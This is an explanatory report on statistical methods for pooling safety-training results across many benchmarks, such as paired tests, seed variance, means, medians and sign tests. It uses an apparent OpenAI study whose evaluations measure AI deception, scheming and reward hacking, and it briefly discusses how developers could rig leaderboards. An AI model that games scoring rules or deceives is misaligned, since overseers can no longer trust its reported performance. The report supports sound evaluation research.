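# How to Combine Evidence That Safety Training Works Across Many Tasks

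## What is being asked, and an example with 53 evaluations

Safety training is any change to a language model's training that should make the model behave more safely, such as by lying less, refusing dangerous requests, or doing a task properly instead of exploiting a loophole in it. To test a change, researchers usually train two models that differ only in that change and run both through several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The results tend to disagree. A method may gain thirty points on one benchmark and two on the next, and lose four on a third. Combining these results into an overall judgment of whether the change works is a fairly old statistical problem, which medical researchers also face when they pool several trials of one drug. It is harder for language models, mostly because benchmarks overlap and training a second copy of a model is expensive.

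In this report, the *intervention* is the change to the training. The *baseline* is the comparison model, trained the same way but without the intervention. The *suite* is all the benchmarks on which researchers test the intervention.

### The OpenAI study

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published an unusually broad test of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* examines whether rewarding good behavior in realistic conversations also improves behavior in situations that look quite different. The team used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely.

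The team used a language model to generate conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations were set in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and each had its own marking criteria. In one, a user writing about curcumin for Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good response should plainly retract the citation and not invent others.

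One model trained on a mixture of 95% standard RL data and only 5% trait conversations. The baseline started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained on standard data only. On new trait conversations the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, which is unsurprising because the model had trained on conversations of that kind. The more interesting test used 53 other evaluations (the paper's word for benchmarks), some public and some internal to OpenAI, that were built independently of the training data. They cover deception, health advice, scheming and reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring rule instead of doing the task.

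The intervention model scored higher on 44 of the 53 evaluations (83%), and the mean difference was +9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. By subtraction, 14 gains were not significant, and neither were the other six results, which were losses or possibly exact ties, since the paper does not separate the two. That leaves 20 of the 53 comparisons undecided.

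In a second, harder test of transfer, the 5% was all health conversations, and the team looked at 19 evaluations outside health.

| | Full intervention, 53 evaluations | Health-only intervention, 19 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Significant gains | 30 | 14 |
| Gains, not significant | 14 | 3 |
| Losses or ties, not significant | 6 | 1 |
| Significant losses | 3 | 1 |
| Mean effect | +9.1 points | +11.3 points |
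| Median effect | not reported | +12.6 points |

Both columns probably show successes, but the success rate in the first column is 83% if we count all gains and 57% if we count only significant ones. The columns are also not independent studies, because several evaluations appear in both and the two intervention models are apparently compared with the same baseline model.

### Basic vocabulary, with numbers from the study

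An *effect* is the intervention model's score minus the baseline's on one benchmark, signed so that positive means safer. On an evaluation of general misalignment, the health-only model scored 0.877 and the baseline 0.840, so the measured effect was +3.7 points. Any positive measured effect, whatever its size, counts as a *win*. The measured effect estimates the true effect, which is the difference the researchers would find if they could test both models on unlimited items of the same kind.

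The *null hypothesis* is the claim that researchers try to refute with a test, usually that the true effect is zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if the null hypothesis were true. For the 3.7 points above it was 0.27, so two models with identical true scores would differ by at least that much, in either direction, in about 27% of such tests. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not significant. The p-value does not mean there is a 27% chance that the intervention did nothing, though people often misread it that way. The result also isn't evidence for a zero effect. A true gain of 7.4 points would fit the data as well as a true gain of zero, because the estimate lies halfway between them.

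A *confidence interval* gives the range of true effects that are compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked that their intervention had not damaged the model's abilities. In one check, the model gained 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with an interval from 2.2 to 7.1. In another, it gained 4.8 points on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with an interval from −1.1 to 10.7 and a p-value of 0.11. The estimates are almost equal, but only the GPQA interval excludes zero.

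In Bayesian statistics, a *posterior distribution* assigns a probability to every possible size of the true effect, given the data and a *prior*, which expresses what the analyst thought plausible beforehand. The study reports no posterior, but a rough one can be calculated from the HMMT interval. The interval's width implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 3.0 points. An analyst whose prior treats all effect sizes as equally plausible would then put the probability of a positive true effect at about 94%. A more skeptical analyst, whose prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, would put it at about 87%, with a best estimate of 2.4 points instead of 4.8.

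### Three questions behind "does it work?"

Someone who asks whether an intervention works may be asking any of three questions. Each question has its own *estimand*, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, and a method that estimates one well can be useless for another.

One question is whether the intervention has any effect anywhere. The null hypothesis is that the true effect is zero on every benchmark in the suite, so a single real effect, whether a gain or a harm, would make it false. We should expect it to be false, since replacing 5% of a model's RL data would probably change something. The 30 significant gains and 3 significant losses in the OpenAI study are easily enough to reject it, at least for the two models tested.

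Another question is whether the average effect is positive. The estimate here is +9.1 points, which is consistent with three significant losses because an average does not determine the effect on any particular evaluation.

Another question is whether the intervention will help on a new task. Developers mostly care about this question, since users bring tasks that no suite contains. The answer depends on both the average effect and how much the effect varies from task to task. Four invented suites of five benchmarks each show how the questions can have different answers. To exclude noise, we assume that the true effects are known exactly. We also assume that a new task is equally likely to resemble any of the five benchmarks.

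| Suite | True effects (points) | Any effect? | Mean effect | Chance that a new task gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9, +9, +9, +9, +9 | yes | +9 | 5 in 5 |
| B | +45, 0, 0, 0, 0 | yes | +9 | 1 in 5 |
| C | +30, +30, +30, −20, −25 | yes | +9 | 3 in 5, with real harm otherwise |
| D | +20, +10, 0, −10, −20 | yes | 0 | 2 in 5 |

Suites A, B and C all have a mean of +9, but they would justify very different decisions. The intervention in suite B repairs one specific fault and might be worth having for that, but nobody should expect it to generalize. The intervention in suite C should come with a warning. The OpenAI results rule out the pattern of suite B, because far too many evaluations improved, and the three significant losses show that suite A is too optimistic. How closely the results resemble suite C depends on the spread of the effects, which can't be determined from the mean and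 the counts.

### A fixed suite, or a sample of tasks

If we ask about the average effect on these 53 evaluations, we treat the suite as fixed, with no uncertainty about which evaluations belong in it. To estimate the effect on new tasks, we have to treat the 53 as a sample from the wider population of situations in which a model might deceive someone, cheat on a task or give bad medical advice. A different sample would have given a different average, so an estimate for the population needs a wider margin of error than one for the suite.

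The same distinction applies to the items inside a benchmark, where the literature has worked it out more fully. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, so that the score becomes an estimate of an underlying skill. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work. A safety researcher will usually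 want generalized accuracy. *Validity*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, notes that hardly anyone cares about the particular items and that people report the score because they expect it to hold more widely.

A further difficulty with whole tasks is that nobody draws a suite at random. The OpenAI team assembled theirs from public benchmarks and evaluations the company had already built. Any conclusion about a wider population of tasks therefore rests on a judgment that the suite resembles it, and the mix matters a good deal. The mean gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations that use data from real production traffic, which implies a mean of about 11.5 points on the other 37. A suite with different proportions would have produced a different overall mean gain from the same two models.

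### Where the variation comes from

The choice of tasks is one reason why a repeated study would give different numbers. There are at least four others.

Test items are the most familiar source of variation, since a small set may happen to suit one model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on RL training, mentions a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

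A model's answers to the same request also vary, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the same 440 unsafe requests five times. The harmfulness scores varied enough that a researcher's conclusion might depend on which run they used.

Graders add their own error. In many safety benchmarks, another language model decides whether an answer is acceptable, and different graders can judge the same answer differently. If a grader is too strict with both models by the same amount, the comparison changes little because the error cancels in the difference, but a grader that scores one model's style more favorably biases the measured effect.

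The remaining source of variation is the training run, which is one complete training of a model. A run depends on random choices such as the order of the data, so repeating it with another random seed, the number that fixes those choices, gives a different model. The evidence on how different is mixed, and studies leave out this source more often than any other.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and ran one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range of 7.7 points was larger than every data and recipe effect they had been interpreting, and the usual error bar for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, did not reflect this variation. With that much spread between seeds, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 runs of each configuration, and a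 3.2-point difference about 40. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three RL runs with the same reward had effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of behavioral dependence. Each effect was statistically significant within its own run, so a team that did only one run could have confidently published a result in either direction.

Other effects are large enough to be clear despite the variation between runs. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety-training methods over three runs each. On one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules), the two averages differed by 12.8 points, while the standard deviations between runs were 1.6 and 0.7. Fraser and colleagues studied how ordinary fine-tuning erodes a model's safeguards, with five seeds per configuration. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, but fine-tuning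 made the model substantially more harmful in every configuration.

Repeating training with only a new seed may also be too narrow. In the RL experiments of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from which training data the researchers drew and from unexplained differences between runs. On the hardest task, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80, so an average with a symmetric error bar describes the results poorly.

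The error bars in the OpenAI paper show the standard error of the mean over samples, which covers random variation in the items and answers. The paper mentions no random seeds and no second run of either model. Strictly, then, its p-values test whether these two models differ, not the broader claim that the intervention makes models safer.

A large suite of benchmarks does not fix this. Suppose, as an invented example, that luck in training moves all of a model's scores up or down together, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 4.2 points (3 × √2). Averaging over 53 benchmarks leaves it at 4.2, because every benchmark shares the same error, and a mean gain of 9.1 points would be only a little over two standard errors from zero. Luck that affects each benchmark separately matters much less. A spread of 4.4 points per benchmark,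 as in the Greek experiment, would give the mean of 53 differences a standard error of about 0.9 points.

The study does contain something close to a repetition. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained three separate models with rewards for beneficial traits (the full version, one without health and science conversations, and one with only health conversations), and each improved on most of the evaluations reported for it. They also trained a model on the trait conversations with an ordinary helpfulness reward, and it showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten representative evaluations. That model is roughly a second baseline run, so a baseline that was weak by chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the study gives no figure for the spread between runs, so nobody can say how much of the 9.1 points would return in a second attempt.

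Studies that don't retrain their models from several seeds usually lack the compute. *SHARD* (2026), another safety-training paper, could not fit this retraining into its compute budget, so it kept each trained model fixed and sampled its answers five times instead. The paper acknowledges that this does not substitute for retraining.

### Scoring both models on the same items

Variation from test items is easier to deal with. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one student scored 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second student is better. A *paired* comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item and measures how much those differences vary. An unpaired comparison doesn't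 match the scores by item.

Miller brought the technique, standard in other sciences, into a general statistical guide for language model evaluation. If SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' scores from item to item, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B).

An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. Two models usually find the same items hard, so r is positive and the paired error is smaller. When the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half. (Miller's own worked example gives the saving as one third, but the formula yields one half with the numbers used there.)

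A paired test could change the conclusion about the health-only model's misalignment result. The reported p-value of 0.27 came from Welch's test, which is unpaired. If both models answered the same items and their scores correlated at 0.5, a paired test on the same 3.7-point gain would give a p-value of about 0.12. At a correlation of 0.8, the p-value would be about 0.014, making the gain significant. The paper doesn't report the correlation, so we can't tell whether a paired test would find a significant gain.

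Pairing can also weaken a result that looks convincing. In Miller's hypothetical example, one model beats another on two of three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than it loses on the third. Paired intervals show that only the loss, by 2.5 points on a benchmark with 5,000 questions, is distinguishable from noise.

Wang has since measured these effects in practice across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. The analysis splits the total variance into one part from the choice of questions and another from the model giving different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons the second part is usually larger, but researchers can shrink it by sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per question.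 Pairing lowers that to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

These figures come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers. Safety benchmarks that rely on a grader's opinion may behave differently, and Wang leaves that question open. Pairing also doesn't remove variation between training runs. If one of the two models came from an unlucky run, a paired test will measure the effect of that bad luck more precisely.

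## Mean, median and other summaries of the effects

To summarize the effects from a suite of benchmarks, an analyst first has to put them on a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which effects look large. The next steps are to pick a summary, such as the mean or the median, and decide how much weight to give each benchmark. Because of these choices, two reasonable analysts can start from the same scores and disagree about whether the intervention helped.

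### Choosing a scale

A drop of ten percentage points in a model's refusal rate can be modest or drastic, depending on where the rate started. If new training lowers the refusal rate on dangerous requests from 50% to 40%, dangerous answers rise by a fifth, from 50 to 60 per hundred requests. If it lowers the rate from 98% to 88%, they rise sixfold, from 2 to 12 per hundred. Users get ten extra dangerous answers per hundred requests in both cases, but in the second, a model that was close to reliable no longer is.

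The simplest scale is the difference in percentage points, p₁ − p₀, where p₀ is the baseline's score and p₁ the intervention model's. Researchers also use three others:

- *Headroom closed* is (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀), the gain as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. If the score is a rate of good behavior, this is the share of the baseline's failures that the intervention removed.
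- *Log odds* start from the odds of success, p / (1 − p). The effect is the natural logarithm of the intervention model's odds minus the logarithm of the baseline's odds.
- A *standardized effect* is the difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of scores from item to item.

Two evaluations from the OpenAI study show how these scales can disagree. The standardized effects assume that each answer simply passes or fails.

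| Scale | Mental health disallowed behavior (0.388 to 0.478) | Deceptive tool use (0.050 to 0.122) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Headroom closed | 15% | 8% |
| Difference in log odds | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Standardized effect | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The mental health gain is larger in points and closes more of the headroom. The tool-use gain is larger on the other two scales, because the score more than doubled from a very low start. Points are the right scale for someone who wants to know how many bad answers users will be spared, and headroom is right for someone who wants to know what share of the problem has gone. Log odds make sense if we expect the intervention to move a score less when it is already near 0% or 100%. That is an assumption about how the behavior works, and it does not follow from the limits at 0% and 100%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*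 (2026) notes that log odds and the closely related probit scale are both natural choices for bounded scores, but neither is uniquely correct.

Each alternative to percentage points has its own problems when scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, if effects are measured as the share of headroom closed, a gain can be at most 100%, but a loss can be much larger. A fall from 98% to 88% counts as −500%, so in an average it would cancel five gains of 100%.

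Log odds become infinite at a perfect score, which the OpenAI model reached on the Emotional Reliance evaluation, where its score rose from 0.874 to 1.000. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants anticipate what users need, does this with the formula ln[(k + 0.5) / (n − k + 0.5)], where k is the number of successes among n items. The result is finite, but it depends heavily on n. For the same two scores, the Emotional Reliance effect would be about 3.4 with 100 items and about 5.7 with 1,000.

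Multiple-choice tests need a further correction, since a model that guesses among four options will get about 25% right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes this guessing rate in its formula for scores. For example, a gain from 30% to 40% on a four-option test is 0.44 in log odds, but 1.25 if we first rescale the scores so that guessing counts as zero.

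Some results can't be converted to any common scale. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) collected 157 headline improvements from papers that used a language model as the judge. Of these, 60 were scores that could be converted to a scale from 0 to 5, and 53 were win rates. The other 44 couldn't be converted, for instance because a paper never stated the range of its scoring rubric. Even when conversion is possible, papers usually leave it to the reader. For example, a difference of 0.2 points on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, is only 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

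Percentage points are probably the best default for most safety work, because they translate directly into numbers of good and bad answers. Repeating the analysis in log odds is still worthwhile when baseline scores differ widely.

### Ten effects, five summaries

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), which is about measuring computer performance, argues that the choice of mean should depend on what the analyst wants to know, regardless of how the data are distributed. To find which machine finishes a set of jobs soonest, for example, the analyst needs a mean that is smallest for the machine with the shortest total time. The geometric mean may not meet this requirement, even when the run times have the distribution for which textbooks recommend it.

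The same advice applies to benchmarks. Suppose an intervention has ten measured effects. Nine run from +1.0 to +2.6 in steps of 0.2, and the tenth is −25.

| Summary | How to calculate it | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the effects and divide by their number | How much do scores change on average, if every benchmark counts equally? | −0.88 |
| Median | Sort the effects and take the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two | What happens on a typical benchmark? | +1.7 |
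| Trimmed mean | Drop the same number of effects at each end, then take the mean | How much do scores change on average, leaving out extremes? | +1.7 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply N values and take the Nth root | By what factor does something change, or how balanced are the gains? | undefined |
| Worst case | Take the lowest effect | How bad is the largest loss? | −25 |

(The trimmed mean here drops one effect at each end. The geometric mean is undefined because one effect is negative.)

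The intervention looks slightly harmful by the mean and slightly helpful by the median. The argument for the median is that a drop of 25 points, when everything else improved a little, might well be a mistake, perhaps because the scoring script could not read the new model's answers. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a bug in their own test software that silently recorded every failed script as a success. Their software tests missed it, and they found it only by combing through the database. A bug that affected just one of two models could create a huge false effect, but the median would barely change. Even if up to four of the ten effects were wrong by any amount, the median would still lie within the range of the correct ones.

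But the median is just as insensitive to real harm. It would still be +1.7 if the −25 were −90. If the three largest gains in the example also became large losses, the median would still be +1.1. It would turn negative only if the fourth-largest gain did too, with half the suite collapsed. In safety, gains on some tasks often can't make up for losses on others. If the −25 came from a test of refusing to help with weapons, nine small gains in politeness would not offset it.

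Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which the mean and median diverge, although it tested people rather than benchmarks. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten had help from Reflection's model, Beam, and ten from a rival, Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but both medians were zero, since 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. The models look equally harmless by the median, but Kimi K3 looks much more dangerous by the mean, almost entirely because of that person. Groups of ten are too small to show whether that person was unusually able or lucky, or represents the small minority who matter most in a threat like this. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material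 help.

Someone has to rerun the benchmark and read the answers to find out whether a loss of 25 points is a bug or a harm, because no summary can show which it is. If the benchmark is broken, removing it is better than relying on the median to limit its effect, as long as the team checks suspiciously large gains just as carefully. If the loss is real, the report should list it separately. In either case, the mean of −0.88 describes the results poorly, because no benchmark in the suite changed by about that amount.

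### The mean and median in the OpenAI study

Jagadeesh and colleagues list both models' scores for 20 evaluations, counting only requests that neither model refused. They excluded refusals to check that the gains did not simply come from refusing, since the intervention model refused more often than the baseline (23.9% against 13.2% across the alignment suite). This restriction changes the effect being estimated. On Emotional Reliance, where refusals rose from 7% to 40%, the gain is 17.5 points on all requests but 12.6 on those both models answered.

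| | All 20 evaluations | Without the 7 trained traits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +11.0 points | +6.1 points |
| Median | +9.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Trimmed mean (10% at each end) | +10.8 points | +5.3 points |
| Worst case | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |

(For the 13 evaluations in the right-hand column, trimming drops one at each end.)

The choice of evaluations matters much more here than the choice between mean and median. Seven of the 20 evaluations measure traits that the intervention was designed to train. These seven average +19.9 points and account for 64% of the total gain. They should be included when assessing whether the training instilled those traits, but left out when assessing whether it generalized to other situations. Leaving them out lowers both the mean and the median by 40% or more.

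The mean is slightly above the median in both columns because a few large gains pull it up. The largest gain outside the trained traits is 21.8 points, on a test of whether a model cheats at impossible coding tasks. In the health-only experiment, the mean was slightly below the median, probably because a few weak or negative results pulled it down.

### The geometric mean and its zeros

The geometric mean suits quantities that multiply. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, uses it to average each model's error relative to a baseline's. With this mean, halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another, whereas the arithmetic mean of ½ and 2 is 1.25, which would look like a 25% increase in error.

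A safety analyst can do the same with failures, measured as the shortfall from a perfect score. On 12 of the 13 OpenAI evaluations outside the trained traits, the geometric mean of the ratios between the intervention model's shortfall and the baseline's is 0.90, a reduction of about 10%. On the thirteenth, Emotional Reliance, the shortfall fell to zero. Including it makes the geometric mean zero, as if the intervention had eliminated every failure on all 13. *fev-bench* avoids such results by treating any ratio below 0.01 as 0.01. Under that rule, adding Emotional Reliance changes the overall reduction from 10% to 36%, and the size of that change depends on the arbitrary cutoff.

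Other researchers use the geometric mean to reward balanced scores. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, compares the scores (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. A team that trains a model to maximize the geometric mean therefore has little reason to sacrifice one benchmark for the others. For this reason, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applies it to the fraction of headroom closed.

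However, the geometric mean of closed headroom is a fragile estimate of how well an intervention works, because it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. In the OpenAI data, the score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning fell from 0.613 to 0.610, so the geometric mean over the 13 evaluations is zero. If that score had risen by 0.003 instead, the geometric mean would have been about 7%. The 0.6-point difference between these two outcomes is probably well within the noise. The geometric mean also can't distinguish this small loss from a loss of 30 points, which would have produced a zero too.

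Replacing zeros with a small positive number can still leave the geometric mean close to zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organizations use AI models, replaces them with one billionth. An organization with perfect scores on two metrics and a zero on the third would still get a geometric mean of 0.001. The index sensibly suggests reporting the geometric mean beside the arithmetic mean. A large gap between them is a sign that strong scores are masking a weak one.

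The type of mean may hardly matter for ranking models. *ATLAS* (2026) tested how 26 models handle long texts and combined three category scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes weak scores even more than the geometric mean. Switching to an arithmetic or geometric mean left the order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. Ranking by each model's lowest score changed the order more, but the correlation was still at least 0.945.

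### When the worst result should decide

Gilda and Gilda argue that safety-critical decisions should be based on the lowest score by default. In their example, a model scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. Fluency is worth little when the statements are false, yet the mean of 0.79 suggests a competent model. The argument is strongest when one failure undermines the model's other strengths, as it does here. It also applies when an attacker can choose which weakness to exploit.

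To show how much this can matter, they reranked the models on Stanford's public HELM leaderboards by each model's lowest score instead of its mean. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tests, none of the top five by mean remained in the top five. The two rankings were broadly similar (a correlation of 0.89), although one model moved 21 places. The rankings changed less on HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tests. Four of the top five stayed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on difficult mathematics problems. No model moved more than eight places.

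Part of the HELM Lite result may come from differences between the tests' scales. The low scores came from tests such as machine translation, at about 0.26, where the score measures overlap with a reference translation and even a good translation scores well below 1. A ranking by lowest score may therefore mostly favor the models that translate best. Using effects instead of raw scores reduces this problem, because subtracting the baseline removes each test's general difficulty.

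Noise is a bigger problem for effects. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be low partly by chance, and this bias grows with the size of the suite. Suppose an intervention has no true effect on any benchmark, and each measured effect has an independent error of 3 points. The worst result would average about −5 points in a suite of ten benchmarks and −7 in a suite of 53. If a team judged interventions by their worst measured effect, running more benchmarks would tend to make them look more harmful.

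The minimum also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. Reflection AI measured how often various models refused harmful requests, or steered the user elsewhere, in 15 categories of harm. Beam's lowest rate was 83.3%, for biological weapons, and Muse Glimmer's was 71.4%, for sexual content. Beam's minimum is higher, but Muse Glimmer scored 87.4% on biological weapons, a category many people would care more about. Averages can also hide differences in the models' lowest rates. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.3 both average between 72% and 73% across the 15 categories, but their lowest rates are 52.4% and 61.9%.

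Gilda and Gilda anticipate the objection that the minimum is too harsh on a model that excels at nine things out of ten. They treat the minimum as one end of a scale of pessimism. The analyst sorts the scores and gives each position in the order a weight. Pessimism is 1 if all the weight is on the lowest score, 0.5 if the weights are equal, and 0 if all the weight is on the highest. Gilda and Gilda ask analysts to declare the value they used. In the ten-effect example, giving half the weight to the −25 and spreading the rest equally over all ten effects produces a pessimism of 0.75 and a result of −12.9. Declaring the value is a good habit, but different summaries can have the same value. The median and the mean both have a pessimism of 0.5, although in this example the median is +1.7 and the mean is −0.88.

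### How much each benchmark should count

A plain mean gives each benchmark the same weight, however many examples it has. *RePolicy* (2026), a paper on detecting unsafe actions by AI agents, combines six safety benchmarks this way, although their sizes range from 289 to 2,653 examples. If every example counted equally, the largest benchmark would have about nine times the weight of the smallest. An intervention that gained 10 points on the smallest benchmark and lost 1 point on the largest would have an average effect across those two of +4.5 points with equal weight per benchmark, but only +0.1 with equal weight per example.

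Weighting every item equally makes sense when the items are a representative sample of what users ask, because the result then estimates the change per request. More often, a benchmark is large because its items were easy to produce, and that doesn't justify giving it more influence.

Another option is equal weight per category. Reflection AI averages the evaluations within each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and then averages the categories. This stops a subject from dominating just because someone wrote many tests for it. The OpenAI paper does not divide its 20 evaluations into categories, but one plausible division is this:

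| Category | Evaluations | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained traits | 7 | +19.9 points |
| Deception and scheming | 4 | +2.1 points |
| Health and mental health | 5 | +7.3 points |
| Other | 4 | +8.7 points |

With equal weight per category, the overall gain is 9.5 points instead of 11.0. Without the trained traits, the two methods give 6.0 and 6.1. The small gain on deception and scheming is a more useful finding, and no overall average would show it. Category weights also depend on how analysts define the categories. Splitting health and mental health into two categories would double that subject's influence. Analysts can also give near-duplicate benchmarks less weight if they can measure the overlap.

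The scale used for scores can implicitly give some benchmarks more weight than others. Before averaging, Reflection AI rescales each score so that a weaker reference model gets 0 and a stronger one gets 1. If the two reference models score 80% and 82% on a benchmark, a gain of one point counts as 0.5. If they score 30% and 70%, the same gain counts as 0.025. A benchmark on which the reference models score similarly can therefore dominate the average.

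None of these rules is right in general. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which compares programs for solving optimization problems, gives equal weight to each family and size of problem, but says that weighting each problem or each run equally could be correct for a different population. It requires only that researchers state the rule before anyone interprets a ranking.

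### How easily a team could manipulate the result

Some summaries are easier to manipulate than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this using election theory, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. A developer cheats by training a model on the test data of certain tasks. The paper calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would need to cheat on to put each model at the top of a leaderboard.

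They compared the mean and the median with two rules that ignore the size of differences. Under *mean win rate*, the leaderboard scores a model by the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. Under *pairwise majority*, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. The table shows the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
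|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

A developer can cheat the mean by training on the tasks with the most room for improvement, because a few huge gains will make up the deficit. Under mean win rate, a huge gain on one task counts no more than a narrow win over every rival, so the developer has to win on nearly every task. The calculation assumes that training on a task raises its score to 100% and never harms performance on other tasks. Real cheating would usually work less well, so the results are better for comparing rules than for predicting how many tasks a developer would need to cheat on.

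A model's mean win rate changes when other models join or leave the leaderboard, and tiny differences in score can change its rank. HELM used mean win rate at first but switched to mean scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025 for these reasons.

Mean win rate has no such advantage when a test compares one intervention with one baseline. The 22 tasks in the table reflect the need to overtake thousands of other models, many of them strong on different tasks. With only two models, the one that wins more tasks has the higher mean win rate, so the rule is the same as pairwise majority. Even a model that starts behind on all 24 tasks needs to move ahead on only 12 to tie.

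A majority can still be harder to overturn than a mean. In the OpenAI study, at least 18 of the 44 wins would have to become losses before the baseline won most of the 53 evaluations. To erase the mean difference, the baseline would need 482 more points in total (53 × 9.1). Gains of 50 points on ten evaluations would be enough, if those evaluations had room for them. In other studies, the majority's advantage could be smaller or absent.

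A team comparing two models can also influence the result by choosing which benchmarks to include, even without training on any test data. Gordienko and colleagues use a fixed set of benchmarks, so their figures do not cover this. Adding the seven trained traits to the other 13 OpenAI evaluations raises the mean by 4.9 points and the median by 3.6, so neither summary offers much protection. A team can guard against this by fixing the benchmarks, scale and weights before it sees any results.

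## Counting wins and ranking effects

A mean or median estimates how large an effect is, but does not show whether chance alone could have produced it. Researchers can check this with a significance test across the suite that treats each benchmark as one observation. The simplest test uses only the number of wins.

### The sign test

If an intervention does nothing, noise will still make the two models' scores differ a little on each benchmark. As long as the noise favors neither model, a win is then as likely as a loss, and the number of wins behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. With N benchmarks, it follows a binomial distribution with probability one half, so the probability of exactly k wins is C(N, k) / 2^N, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k benchmarks out of N. The *sign test* adds up these probabilities for the observed number of wins and every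 higher number.

With ten benchmarks, there are 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Ten of them contain exactly nine wins and one contains ten, so the probability of at least nine wins is 11/1,024.

| Wins out of 10 | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

Six wins are unremarkable, eight are borderline and nine are strong evidence. These p-values are *one-sided*, meaning they count only results in the intervention's favor. A *two-sided* p-value also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value, to 0.021 for nine wins. Two-sided values are safer in safety work, since a team would want to know if an intervention had lost on nine benchmarks out of ten.

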